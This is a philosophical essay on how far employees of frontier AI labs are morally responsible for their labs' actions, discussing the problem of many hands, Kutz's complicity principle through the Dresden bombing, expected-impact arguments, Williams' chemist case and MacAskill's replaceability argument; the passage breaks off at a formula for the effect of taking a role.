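# How far staff at AI labs are responsible for what their labs do, and whether they may defer to their leaders

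## What responsibility for an organisation's actions means

Moral responsibility means being answerable for something, so that blame, praise or a duty to make amends can be fitting. Much of the philosophy on the subject concerns one person doing one thing. In an organisation, though, each person adds a little to an effect that none could produce alone, and most carry out decisions that somebody else made. This difficulty arose long ago in armies, ministries and manufacturing companies. It now arises at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), where some staff believe that their employer's products could one day do catastrophic harm. Such a person might be responsible for everything the lab does, for a small part of it, or only for her own tasks. Skerker (2013) wrote *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual Moral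 Responsibility in Organizations* with people considering a career in business or the military in mind, and noted that relatively few authors had tried to assess how far individuals are responsible for collective action within organisations.

### Causing, blame, liability and repair

A person can be "responsible" for something in one sense but not in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and causes an explosion. If she had no reason to expect one, she is still a cause of it but may well not be to blame. Nobody would think a young child who caused an explosion answerable in the way an adult would be.

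Legal liability differs from moral responsibility. A court may make parents pay for what their young child broke without finding that the parents did anything wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* contrasts it with the ordinary idea that people are responsible for their own faults. The law also permits plenty of conduct that is wrong.

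Responsibility can also mean a duty to put things right, which Blomfield (2023), writing about climate change, calls remedial responsibility. This is a special obligation to help remedy a problem, and it falls only on those who stand in the right relation to it. Being to blame for the problem is one such relation, but having helped cause it, having benefited from it, or being able to fix it might also be enough. An early employee whose shares in a company have made her rich might therefore owe something towards repairing the harm the company did, even if nobody could fairly blame her for it.

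Blame is the most demanding of these notions. Philosophers usually attach two conditions to it, control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, so that she falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John must have acted freely and had some grasp of what he was doing. If he took the button for a light switch, he seems blameless, unless the mistake was his fault, say because he ignored a conspicuous warning sign above the button.

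Philosophers disagree about how much John must have known to be responsible. Some hold that he must have believed Mary might break her arm, others only that he must have believed someone might get hurt. The difference matters for people who build new technology, because they can often foresee the kind of harm it might do but rarely the particular harm. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have defended a more radical position, that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew at the time to be wrong. This would excuse many people, since few of those who fail to read a warning sign think they are doing wrong as they walk past it. A related view holds that wrongdoers are blameworthy only if they are conscious that what they are doing is wrong. Critics reply that people could then avoid blame by not thinking about what they do. This objection has force inside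 companies, where an engineer can easily avoid asking what her product is for.

Someone accused of doing wrong can offer a justification or an excuse. A justification shows that the act was not wrong, as when a paramedic cracks a patient's rib because restarting the heart required pressing that hard. An excuse admits the wrong but shows that the person is less to blame for it, as when a nurse gives the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle. An employee who says "My work makes the lab safer" is attempting a justification, and we have to look at what the work does to judge it. "I had no idea they would sell it to an army" is an excuse, and its strength depends on what the employee knew or should have found out.

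### Thompson's problem of many hands

These conditions are harder to apply inside an organisation than to John. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. He called this the problem of many hands. Engineers use the phrase in a slightly stronger sense. In *The problem of many hands* (Oxford University Press), it means a responsibility gap, where a group is jointly responsible for an outcome but hardly any responsibility can be assigned to its individual members.

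One common response is to hold the person at the top of the chain of authority responsible. Thompson thought this unrealistic because people at the top have only imperfect control over those below them, according to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of unsigned student notes on his article. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) also observed that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, at least in politics, and that the search for anyone else who was responsible often stops there.

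The opposite response spreads responsibility over the whole group. Whatever each member did, all are then equally to blame or none is, so an official who protested against a policy is judged the same as one who kept quiet. Thompson's later work includes an example of the practical harm. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals. It instead diagnosed a "failure of imagination", which did not show readers which offices to redesign.

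Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her acts or omissions were a cause of it (the causal criterion) and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion (the volitional criterion). To apply this in a large organisation, Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, recommends describing outcomes narrowly. His example is the BP oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. It may not be possible to name any one person who caused the environmental damage, but it is probably possible to name some people who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. A person also need not be the main cause of an outcome to be responsible for it. An executive may have contributed less to the disaster than the crew on the rig and still deserve more prominent mention, if the executive's contribution was a dereliction of duty.

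People use different excuses to deny that they meet each criterion. For the causal criterion, they say, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson grants that this is more often true in organisations than in private life, because staff are easier to replace. But if the excuse clears one person, it also clears the next in line, and so on until nobody is responsible. He therefore amends the criterion so that an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it. Braham and van Hees use a similar test in *Voids or Fragmentation*. They count an act as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without that act.

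One could object that an unwelcome conclusion can still be true, and that some bad outcomes really are nobody's responsibility. Braham and van Hees describe such a case. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, there are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a choice that made it less likely. Organisations are seldom like this. The clerk who says that someone else would have stamped the form could have left it unstamped, and so could the other person. Thompson's argument does not settle whether the clerk ought to have refused, given that refusing would have changed nothing.

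The other causal excuse is "It's not my job." According to Wikisum, this can be a valid excuse for people whose role really is remote from the decision. It does not automatically excuse an adviser who recommended a course of action but left the choice to someone else, because that depends largely on how influential the adviser was.

People contest their responsibility under the volitional criterion by pleading that they did not know, or that they had no choice. Thompson argues that ignorance does not excuse an executive who failed to foresee a drilling team's particular blunder if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are wherever there are strong incentives to finish fast. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean only that they did not choose the options in front of them, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the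 ship. The captain is still responsible for what he does with the options he has. Thompson writes that regulators perhaps had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but that they had the authority to insist on a matching investment in safety.

Thompson concedes that even a careful investigator who applies all this will sometimes find that the harm exceeds what all the individuals together can reasonably be held responsible for. For the future, he proposes that an organisation appoint named overseers who watch over its structure and are held responsible if they fail to correct known defects. They need to be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and they need to know the organisation well. It is hard to meet both requirements, because inside knowledge tends to come from friends and colleagues in the organisation. Anyone who sets up a safety team within a company faces the same difficulty.

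### Whether the organisation can be responsible

People often blame companies as well as individuals. Some philosophers think this is a loose way of speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* quotes H. D. Lewis, who in 1948 called collective responsibility "barbarous" because he thought only individuals can be guilty. Manuel Velasquez argued more mildly that a corporation's members design its policies on purpose, so they are responsible for the harm, each to the extent that they took part in making, carrying out or overseeing the policy.

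On the other side, Peter French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for distinguishing the company's decisions from somebody's personal wishes. Through this structure, the choices of many employees become an act done for the company's own reasons. Joel Feinberg gives the example of a philosophy department that promises to supervise a student's dissertation. The two members who agreed to do it are no longer there, and none of those who remain is willing to take over. The department has broken its promise, but it is hard to blame any one of the remaining members for the breach. This view seems right, at least for organisations that can act on a plan, follow rules and change course when others blame them.

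Even if a lab can be responsible in its own right, that does not absolve its staff. On French's own account, the corporate act is a redescription of what employees did, and under the original description it is still their act. Thompson adds that whether an organisation is a moral agent matters less than it seems. A government can fine a company either way, and in both cases people bear the cost and have to carry out the reforms. He accepts holding organisations responsible but objects to holding only them responsible.

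### Why responsibility does not come in shares

Responsibility is not a fixed sum, so employees are not less responsible just because their company is also responsible, and a thousand employees do not each bear a thousandth of the responsibility. Michael Zimmerman's example of people who push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle shows why. If Ruth pushes the boulder alone, knowing that there is a driver below, she is responsible for killing him. If Tom pushes too, but Ruth is just as strong and just as determined, his help does not halve her responsibility, because she has still done the same thing, with the same knowledge, to the same man. Zimmerman concludes that each participant is fully responsible, except for someone who acted under coercion or lacked the capacity to understand.

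Others, including Feinberg and Larry May, would scale each person's responsibility to what they contributed. If the boulder was too heavy for Ruth alone, her push supplied only part of the force, and perhaps she is somewhat less responsible for the death. This still doesn't support the idea that a fixed sum of responsibility is divided among the people involved. If a gust of wind had helped her instead of Tom, her contribution would shrink just as much, but nobody else would be there to take the rest of the blame. How responsible she is depends on what she did, what she knew and what she could have avoided. The number of people involved matters only where it changes one of those.

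Compensation differs from fault because it has to add up to the loss, and courts do divide it. Thompson (2004) points out in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one official can be more responsible than another without implying that their degrees of fault correspond to shares of a payment.

Colleagues may also be responsible for different features of the same result. Braham and van Hees imagine an appointments committee whose vote is tied three ways between Ben and Alice, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie for Ben. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for the choice of field but not for the appointment of a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of procedures in which no one person can dictate the result, guaranteeing that somebody is always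 responsible requires allowing responsibility to fragment like this.

### The staff of a frontier lab

Staff at a frontier lab can be responsible for many such features. The leadership decides which models to train, how to split computing power between teams, when to release a model and whom to sell it to. Capabilities staff make the models more powerful or more useful by devising training methods, preparing data, running the clusters of chips and building products. Safety teams try to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the lab's own models, for instance by testing whether a model will help a user make a weapon. Lawyers, recruiters, accountants and other support staff keep the company going. These roles overlap. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell, and a reassuring result from the safety team may persuade the leadership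 to go ahead with a release.

Three questions about the responsibility of lab staff remain open, and eight cases, from wartime bombing to recent resignations, bear on them. The oldest question is how far an employee is responsible for effects that many people produce together. A lab's net effect is all the good and harm it does, compared with a world in which it did not exist, and hardly any employee changes it much. She may still be responsible for it because she takes part in the lab's work, as Christopher Kutz's theory of complicity suggests. Or she may be responsible only for the effect of her role, meaning the good and harm that follow from her taking the job. That effect could be close to nothing if somebody else would do the same work.

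Deference means acting on a leader's decision or judgement in place of one's own. Going along with the leadership might be justified if the leaders had the right to decide or knew better. It might only be excused if the employee would have lost her livelihood by refusing. Sometimes it is neither justified nor excused.

The last question is whether working on safety changes how responsible someone is. A member of a safety team can say that she is there to reduce the harm, and a critic can say that her work helps the lab to carry on. Both may be true at once, and it is not obvious whether she is less responsible than a capabilities researcher or responsible for something else.

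## The bombing of Dresden: taking part without making a difference

On the night of 13 February 1945, British bombers set fire to the centre of Dresden, in eastern Germany. American aircraft bombed the city again over the next two days. The fires merged into a firestorm that used up the oxygen, and many people suffocated in their shelters. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, used the raids as a test case in his book *Complicity* (2000). Peter Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* gives Kutz's figures: 1,000 aircraft, 8,000 crewmen, about 35,000 dead, and many thousands more who planned the operation or supported it from the ground. Kutz supposed that exactly as many people would have died if only 999 aircraft had flown. If so, any airman could truthfully tell a survivor that he had made no difference.

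Historians now give lower figures. *When infernal visions of hell rained from the night sky*, a Times Higher Education review of the essay collection *Firestorm*, puts the attacking force at nearly 800 aircraft and the dead at 25,000 or more. Kutz also thought that the raids had no strategic value, and that this was almost certainly obvious when the commanders ordered them. The Wilson Quarterly's *Sifting Dresden's Ashes* reports that not everyone agrees and that Dresden did contain military targets. But Kutz's argument depends only on there being a wrong that thousands of people did together and that hardly any of them could have prevented alone.

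### The Complicity Principle

Two common-sense principles would clear the airmen of responsibility. The first, which Kutz calls the Individual Difference Principle, is that a person is accountable for a harm only if something she did made a difference to whether it occurred. The second, the Control Principle, is that she is accountable only for events she can control. If these principles are true, almost nobody is accountable for Dresden except the few commanders who could have called off the raids, which makes it an extreme case of the problem of many hands.

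Under Kutz's own Complicity Principle, a person is accountable for what others do if she intentionally takes part in the wrong they do or the harm they cause. She is accountable for everything the group does together, however much or little difference she made to it. Each airman is therefore accountable for the firestorm as well as for his own bombs.

To take part intentionally is to act on what Kutz calls a participatory intention. *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Lawson 2011) quotes his definition of this as an intention to do one's part in a collective act, where one's part is the task one ought to perform if the group is to reach its shared goal. Suppose two friends plan a picnic, and one buys the cheese while the other buys the wine. Each shops so that they can have a picnic together, so each is an author of the picnic as well as of her own purchase. Other philosophers,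 such as Michael Bratman, require more of people who act together. Bratman thinks that each must know of the other's intention and must have her own partly because of it. Kutz requires only that their goals overlap, because he wants his account to cover people who say that they were just doing their job, and members of crime syndicates that deliberately keep each person ignorant of what the others do.

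An airman can be accountable in this sense without being guilty of 35,000 murders. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of the book, Kutz (2000) holds that anyone who intentionally participates is accountable in some form, and that the fitting response depends on her position and her relation to the victims. Levine would not accuse the airmen of homicide, but he thinks they owe regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany. We would ask none of this of someone who had spent the war at home in Iowa. There would be something wrong with a man who admitted that his group had killed 35,000 civilians for no military purpose, but did not care because just as many would have died without him.

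### A mechanic, a cook and an unwilling airman

A mechanic who services the bombers' engines has a participatory intention, because he does the work so that the aircraft can fly raids. He may not know that tonight's target is Dresden, and may intend only to help bomb German cities. This could affect how much blame he deserves, but he is still taking part.

The cook is a harder case, because airmen have to eat whether or not they fly raids. A cook who works on the base keeps the station's hours, feeds the crews before take-off, and has her job because a bomber station needs cooks. On Kutz's view she probably takes part, though her part is a minor one. A baker in the nearby town who sells bread to both airmen and farmers does not, because she can explain everything she does without mentioning the raids. The distinction may seem thin, since both women feed the airmen.

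Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* discusses Kutz's own examples of people at the edge of a project, which come from research and engineering. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them are used to make land mines. Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university lab on research funded by the US Defense Department into a technology that is likely to end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that what she does there makes no sense apart from the larger project. She and the engineer can be complicit in the weapons without wanting them.

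For the same reason, hating the raid does not clear an airman of complicity. He may fly only because he fears a court martial, but if he steers for the target and releases the bombs on the signal, he intends to do his part. Jensen (2018), in *Complicity and the responsibility dilemma*, notes that on one reading Kutz counts even people who act under coercion as complicit. They would then need an excuse, and a serious threat is a good one. An airman who pretends to cooperate but drops his bombs on an empty field is different, because he does not intend to do his part.

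Margaret Gilbert objects that, on a strong reading of Kutz's principle, we might reasonably blame any one airman for the destruction of the city, which seems far too harsh. Kutz answers that participants differ in how close they are to the core of the project. In a company that sells land mines, the vice-president for sales has to persuade customers to buy the mines, perhaps by stressing how destructive they are. The engineer has to make them work, and the shipping clerk only has to get packages to the right place. All three are responsible for the sales, the vice-president most and the clerk least. Lawson says this is because their jobs differ in how far they force each person to treat the company's goal as her own. The amount of work matters much less, so a clerk who works twelve-hour shifts is not more to blame than a vice-president who comes in now and then to make a decision.

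### Whether an accomplice has to be a cause

Several philosophers think that Kutz gave up on causation too early. Björn Petersson points out that an airman who made no difference may still have been a cause, and Braham and van Hees's test for causes also allows this. Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, likewise denies that an effect has to depend on each of its causes. David Lewis kept the idea that effects depend on causes, but he included how and when something happens as well as whether it does. With one fewer crew, Dresden would have burned in a slightly different pattern. On either account, the airman cannot tell the survivors that he did not cause their suffering.

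Kutz had considered the point about patterns and thought such differences need not matter morally. The point also seems to make too many people causes of the raid, since even a mother whose letter was in a pilot's pocket changed it in some minute detail. Petersson replies that causal involvement is only a necessary condition for responsibility, and that how much blame each person deserves depends on other things, especially what they intended.

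Petersson also discusses harms that nobody pursues together. The cod stock off Newfoundland collapsed because too many trawlers fished there, and one trawler fewer would not have saved it. The fishermen had no joint project, so Kutz's principle does not apply to them. If a person who makes no difference also causes nothing, then nobody is responsible for the collapse.

Lawson has a similar worry about motorists and climate change, and proposes widening the principle to cover people who don't share a goal. In his version, a person is accountable for what others do when she knowingly contributes to a harmful outcome that results from all their contributions. He allows, however, that many contributors can justify what they do, such as a shipping clerk with a family to support and few other jobs open to him. Lawson also holds that participants can be blameworthy whether or not they make a causal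 contribution. That is harder to defend under the wider principle, because without a shared goal it is unclear what else could make someone a contributor.

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that accomplices always make a causal contribution through what the main wrongdoer does. Someone who lends a burglar tools is an accomplice even if the burglar could have got in without them, so long as the tools helped. Even if the loan leads to no more burglaries overall, Gardner argues, the lender has replaced a burglary he had no part in with one he helped with, and he may not treat the two as cancelling out. He has to answer only for the burglary he helped with, and he could cite preventing the other as a justification only if he had lent the tools for that purpose.

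Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, answered with a New Zealand case. A man named Larkin overheard people at a party talking about robbing a liquor store and, without telling them, went to keep watch outside. The court found that he had arrived after the burglary was over. Kutz asks us to suppose that Larkin had been on time, but that somebody else had shouted a warning a moment before he could. Kutz thinks Larkin would still have been an accomplice, despite having no effect on the burglary, because he did something that could have helped. Gardner thinks a failed attempt to assist may be wrong but is not complicity. Jensen also thinks that an intention with no effect is not enough. In his example, a lookout falls asleep during a bank robbery in which two witnesses die. He denies that her intention to take part could by itself make it permissible to kill her in their defence.

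This question matters little for most of the men who flew to Dresden, because they did drop bombs. It matters for a crew who turned back when their engine failed over the North Sea. On Kutz's view they share responsibility for the firestorm, while on Gardner's they only tried to contribute to it. They have a good deal to answer for either way. But we would expect them to be relieved afterwards that they never arrived, which would be odd if it made no difference to what they had done, so Gardner's causal view seems better here.

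Pauer-Studer objects instead that Kutz relies too much on psychology. Kutz argues that Miriam cannot plausibly keep believing that she only works in the lab. Pauer-Studer replies that some people can, because they rationalise so well that they feel no tension, and that this should not free them from complicity. Kutz agrees that self-deception is no defence, but Pauer-Studer thinks he needs a firmer basis for saying so, and she would look for it in the rules and aims that define a job. A basketball player can commit a foul and still be a player, but he cannot reject the rules altogether. Likewise, someone whose profession exists only as part of a wrongful practice cannot coherently describe his work as harmless. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge. Whatever he thought of himself, he was enforcing SS law when he prosecuted concentration camp officers for corruption and unauthorised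 killings while the authorised killings went on.

### Whether small contributions count after all

A single aircraft may have added to the death toll. Dividing 25,000 deaths by 800 aircraft gives about 31 deaths for each. One crew probably added fewer, since the firestorm would have killed many of the same people anyway, but it would be surprising if no crew had added any. Some philosophers therefore still hold that people are responsible for the difference they make, and argue that small contributions make a difference more often than we think.

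In Derek Parfit's example of the harmless torturers, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a thousand torturers used to have one victim each, and each turned a switch a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought that every torturer still acts wrongly. In the book he leaned towards the explanation that some harms are too small to notice. A victim is far worse off after a thousand turns than at the start, which would be impossible if no single turn made her worse off, so some of the turns must have harmed her. He later preferred to say that each act is wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, which is closer to Kutz's view.

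In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), an essay that grew out of Parfit's discussion, Kagan looks at cases where most contributions have no effect but a few have a large one. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 50 and sends for another crate each time she has sold 50. Only every fiftieth customer affects how many chickens die, by triggering an order for 50 more. A customer who does not know her place in the sequence has a 1 in 50 chance of triggering 50 deaths, so the expected harm of her purchase is 1/50 × 50 = 1 chicken, the same as if the butcher killed one chicken for each customer. The result is the same for a crate of any size N, because 1/N × N is always 1 (*Consequentialism and Individual Impact*, a 2011 blog post summarizing Kagan).

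Parfit (1981) showed why it is a mistake to ignore even a very small chance of making a difference. On one estimate, a voter in a US presidential election had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result, which would affect more than 200 million Americans. The expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate was therefore more than twice the average American's gain from that candidate's victory, minus the burden of voting.

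Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, objects to this reasoning because real supply chains have slack. Suppose the butcher orders ten crates every week, throws away whatever she cannot sell, and would cut the order only if sales fell far below usual. Then one customer's decision not to buy is very unlikely to change the order. If the chance that it prevents an order is 1 in 1,000, the expected saving is 50/1,000, or a twentieth of a chicken. The average effect of all the purchases is still one chicken each, but we cannot infer from that average what one purchase more or less would do.

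A defender of Kagan can reply that slack runs out, because each customer who stays away brings the butcher a little closer to cutting her order and makes the next customer's choice more likely to matter. This is true over a long period, but it does not bring the figure back to one for somebody who knows that sales are far from the threshold. How much a small contribution matters then depends on how the particular system works, which outsiders often cannot find out.

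Julia Nefsky doubts that there is always a threshold to cross. Kagan thinks there must be one even in the case of the torturers, because at some point a turn of the switch would lead the victim to report more pain. Nefsky replies that "more pain" may be vague in the way that "heap" is vague. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing thousands does. If pain is like this, there may be no turn that triggers more harm, and so no probability of triggering it to multiply by its size. Nefsky proposes that a person can help to bring something about without making a difference to it, as long as it might still fail to come about because too few people act in that way.

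### How people choose when a group decides

People seem to behave differently when their own choice is unlikely to decide the result. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered people money if they agreed to the killing of mice. Some people decided alone, each about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and eight mice died if even one person in the group agreed. A significantly larger share agreed in the groups than alone. The researchers found the same pattern when they used charitable donations instead of mice.

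According to HCEO's *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2016), a summary from a research network at the University of Chicago, every mouse in the group condition died. This reflects less badly on the participants than it seems to, because a group's mice were spared only if all eight members refused to kill. Even if half of all people refused, that would happen only about once in 256 times.

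The participants who changed their behaviour were not necessarily reasoning badly. A vote to kill matters only if the other seven all refuse. If each of them refuses half the time, the vote has a 1 in 128 chance of killing eight mice, which is an expected harm of a sixteenth of a mouse. Someone who chose to kill when deciding alone killed one mouse for certain. By Kagan's method, the vote would therefore be much less harmful, although a group who all reasoned this way would almost certainly kill all eight. The method works well when thresholds recur, as with the crates, but when there is a single threshold and everyone expects somebody else to cross it, the expected harms add up to far less than the harm that occurs. Lawson's principle avoids this result by holding each person who votes to kill accountable for all eight deaths, because each knowingly contributes to them.

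### An employee whose absence would go unnoticed

Organisations often make their members dispensable on purpose. *Difference-making and the control relation that grounds responsibility in hierarchical groups* (Himmelreich 2023) gives the example of a commander who orders several soldiers to shoot an innocent person and sends them to different posts. The soldier whose post the victim passes first will shoot, but if he refused, another would. Companies with no bad intent also train several people for each task, so that the work continues when one of them is ill.

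Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab maintains the software that feeds data into training runs. If she had never joined, her colleagues would have done her work, and the lab would have released the same models on the same dates. Suppose also that one of them does great harm, and that the lab was wrong to train it.

On Kutz's principle, she is accountable for that harm because she intentionally took part in training the model. Nobody at the lab wanted the harm, but the principle covers harm a group causes as well as wrongs it sets out to do. She is less to blame than the executive who decided on the release, and the cook in the lab's canteen is less to blame still. Lawson would hold her accountable only if she knew she was contributing to something harmful. That condition is hard to apply if all anybody knew beforehand was that there was a risk.

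She might say that she only looks after the data. On Pauer-Studer's view, even if she sincerely believes this, she cannot coherently separate her job from what the lab is trying to do if doing it well means getting the next model trained sooner. On Gardner and Petersson's view, she contributed to the harm because her software went into the model, even though her colleagues could have managed without her. Someone who spent the same year on a project that the lab abandoned may have contributed nothing to the model, in which case they would not consider him an accomplice to what it did.

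Kagan would consider the difference the engineer might make by leaving. Suppose the lab can absorb most departures, but every fiftieth one delays the next model by 30 days. If she doesn't know how many people have left before her, her departure has a 1 in 50 chance of causing that delay, so the expected delay is 0.6 of a day. Budolfson would warn that a well-staffed lab may be nowhere near a threshold. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the expected delay is about 43 minutes, though even that could matter a great deal if the model is dangerous enough. On Nefsky's view, she may have a reason to leave even if her own departure delays nothing, as long as enough engineers might still leave to slow the lab down. These figures assume that the lab doesn't fill her post.

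## The chemist offered weapons work: a job someone else would take

When someone turns down a job, the employer usually hires someone else, who may do more harm in it. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism and Williams attacked it.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor and he cannot find a job. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man is not too keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whether or not George joins it. He also knows that if George refuses, the post will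 go to a chemist of George's age who has no scruples about the work and would probably push it along faster. This alarms the older man and is part of why he wants George to have the job. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

Utilitarians think the right act is the one that leads to the most well-being overall. They would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and he found it revealing that utilitarians would consider it obvious.

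A utilitarian compares what happens if George accepts the job with what happens if he refuses, and it doesn't matter to the comparison that someone else does the damage if he refuses. Williams calls the resulting view negative responsibility: if I am responsible for what I bring about, I am just as responsible for what I fail to prevent. On this view, George would be as responsible for his rival's weapons as for his own. Williams objects that this overlooks the rival, who has his own intentions and projects and decides for himself whether to take the opportunity George's refusal gives him.

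### What Williams meant by integrity

Williams uses "integrity" to mean that a person's actions flow from what she takes most seriously, rather than to mean honesty. We can give up many of the things we want, such as a good dinner, when other people's needs outweigh them. But people also have what Williams calls commitments. These may be to a cause, a person or a career, and people may have built their lives around them. George's opposition to chemical weapons is a commitment. As a utilitarian he would have to treat it as one satisfaction among others, and drop it whenever other people's plans meant that other satisfactions outweighed it. If the rival had decided to study dyes instead, George could have kept his principles. Williams calls this utilitarian demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

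Williams thinks that counting George's misery in the laboratory as a harm does not repair the utilitarian answer. If taking the job is right, George's guilt rests on a mistake by utilitarian standards, and a utilitarian should give it little or no weight. Williams gives the example of a society in which most people cannot bear the presence of a harmless racial minority. If all distress counts, whatever beliefs it rests on, enough of it could justify removing the minority. To avoid that conclusion, a utilitarian has to ignore feelings that depend on non-utilitarian beliefs, including George's.

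Williams did not think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In another of his cases, a traveller called Jim meets a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot. If Jim shoots one of them, the captain will let the others go. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, and remarked that the villagers have no interest in Jim's integrity, whereas George's wife has some interest in George's. But the people whom the rival's weapons might kill have no interest in George's integrity either. The main difference is that they are far away and unidentified. Williams left open how much that matters, but if it matters little, he was too confident about George.

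Some utilitarians, including Peter Railton and Derek Parfit, reply that their theory may require people not to think like utilitarians. The world may go better if chemists have firm convictions than if they recalculate with every job offer. Williams foresaw this reply and thought it left almost nothing of utilitarianism except the demand that people have whatever habits of thought are best. The reply doesn't help George much either, because under utilitarianism accepting the job would still be the right act, even if it would be better for people like him to be incapable of accepting it.

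In *Against commitment*, Venkatesh (2022) agrees with Williams that a utilitarian cannot have commitments of this kind, but thinks nobody should have them. All our projects depend on other people. George could not have become a chemist without the many people who fed him and made his equipment. Venkatesh argues that, because of this dependence, several principles that appeal to non-utilitarians, such as a duty to rescue, also require us to regard our projects as things we might have to give up. George can keep opposing chemical weapons on this view, but he should treat the job as an open question. That is a fair request, though George can consider the offer seriously and still turn it down.

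### MacAskill's replaceability argument

Forty years later, the older chemist's reasoning had become career advice. William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) describes Sophie, a graduate who wants to do as much good as she can. Suppose she could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. Many people apply for such jobs, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire someone almost as good, who might save nine. Taking the job would therefore save only one more life a week. If she instead took a well-paid job and gave most of her salary away, nearly all of the donations would be extra, because whoever would otherwise have had that job would probably have given very little.

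MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could earn enough to fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. If half the good she would do as a charity worker would happen without her, she does 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as much good by donating.

The same reasoning applies to harm. MacAskill concluded that it is often better to donate from a well-paid but morally controversial career, such as one in oil or arms, than from a blameless career that pays less. He meant that people have more altruistic reason to choose the controversial career, and he did not address whether they are obliged to.

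One objection is that we may not harm some people to benefit others. A surgeon, for example, may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs. MacAskill replies that Sophie may not be making anyone worse off. If she becomes an engineer at an oil company, about as much carbon dioxide goes into the air as if the company had hired the next candidate, or slightly less if she is careful. Her donations help people and her work leaves nobody worse off, so her case is more like Jim's than the surgeon's.

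A trader who speculates in wheat is in a different position, because she will hurt some people her replacement would not have hurt. If she does less damage overall than her replacement would have, MacAskill compares her to someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does at least as much damage, she needs to do far more good with her donations, and the harm must be an unintended side effect.

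MacAskill gives the historical example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill thinks that anyone who objects on grounds of harm has to explain why we admire him. One explanation is that Schindler was working against the people he supplied. Someone who takes a harmful job for the salary normally has to do it well enough to keep it. George would resemble Schindler only if he planned to work slowly on purpose, which is more or less what the older chemist hopes for.

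The other objection is about integrity. MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George but thinks many people are not in George's position. Plenty of graduates have no deep objection to oil or finance, and others object because of a mistake. A climate campaigner may object to oil companies because they heat the planet, without realising that she could do more to cool it by working for one and donating her pay. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving.

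If we accept this reply, it is hard not to apply it to George too. If his aim is a world with fewer chemical weapons, he makes the campaigner's mistake when he turns the job down. His refusal makes sense if he is instead committed to not making such weapons himself. But the campaigner might likewise be committed to not drilling for oil, and then she is not mistaken either.

MacAskill excluded careers he called reprehensible, such as hit man and concentration camp guard, partly because the moral reasons against them are much stronger. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a 2015 blog post, objected that replaceability by itself does not exclude these careers, since a hit man can also say that somebody else would have taken the contract. In a comment on the post, Richard Yetter Chappell proposed drawing the line at jobs that involve gross violations of people's rights.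 The blogger replied that the work would still be reprehensible if ten hit men each gave their victim a dose of poison too small to kill him, but the doses together killed him.

### Working out the effect of a role

When MacAskill compares Sophie with her replacement at the charity, he leaves out what the replacement does if Sophie gets the job, and the comparison also has to include what Sophie would have done otherwise. With both added, the effect of taking a role is:

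what one does in it − what the replacement would have done in it + what the replacement does elsewhere − what one would have done elsewhere

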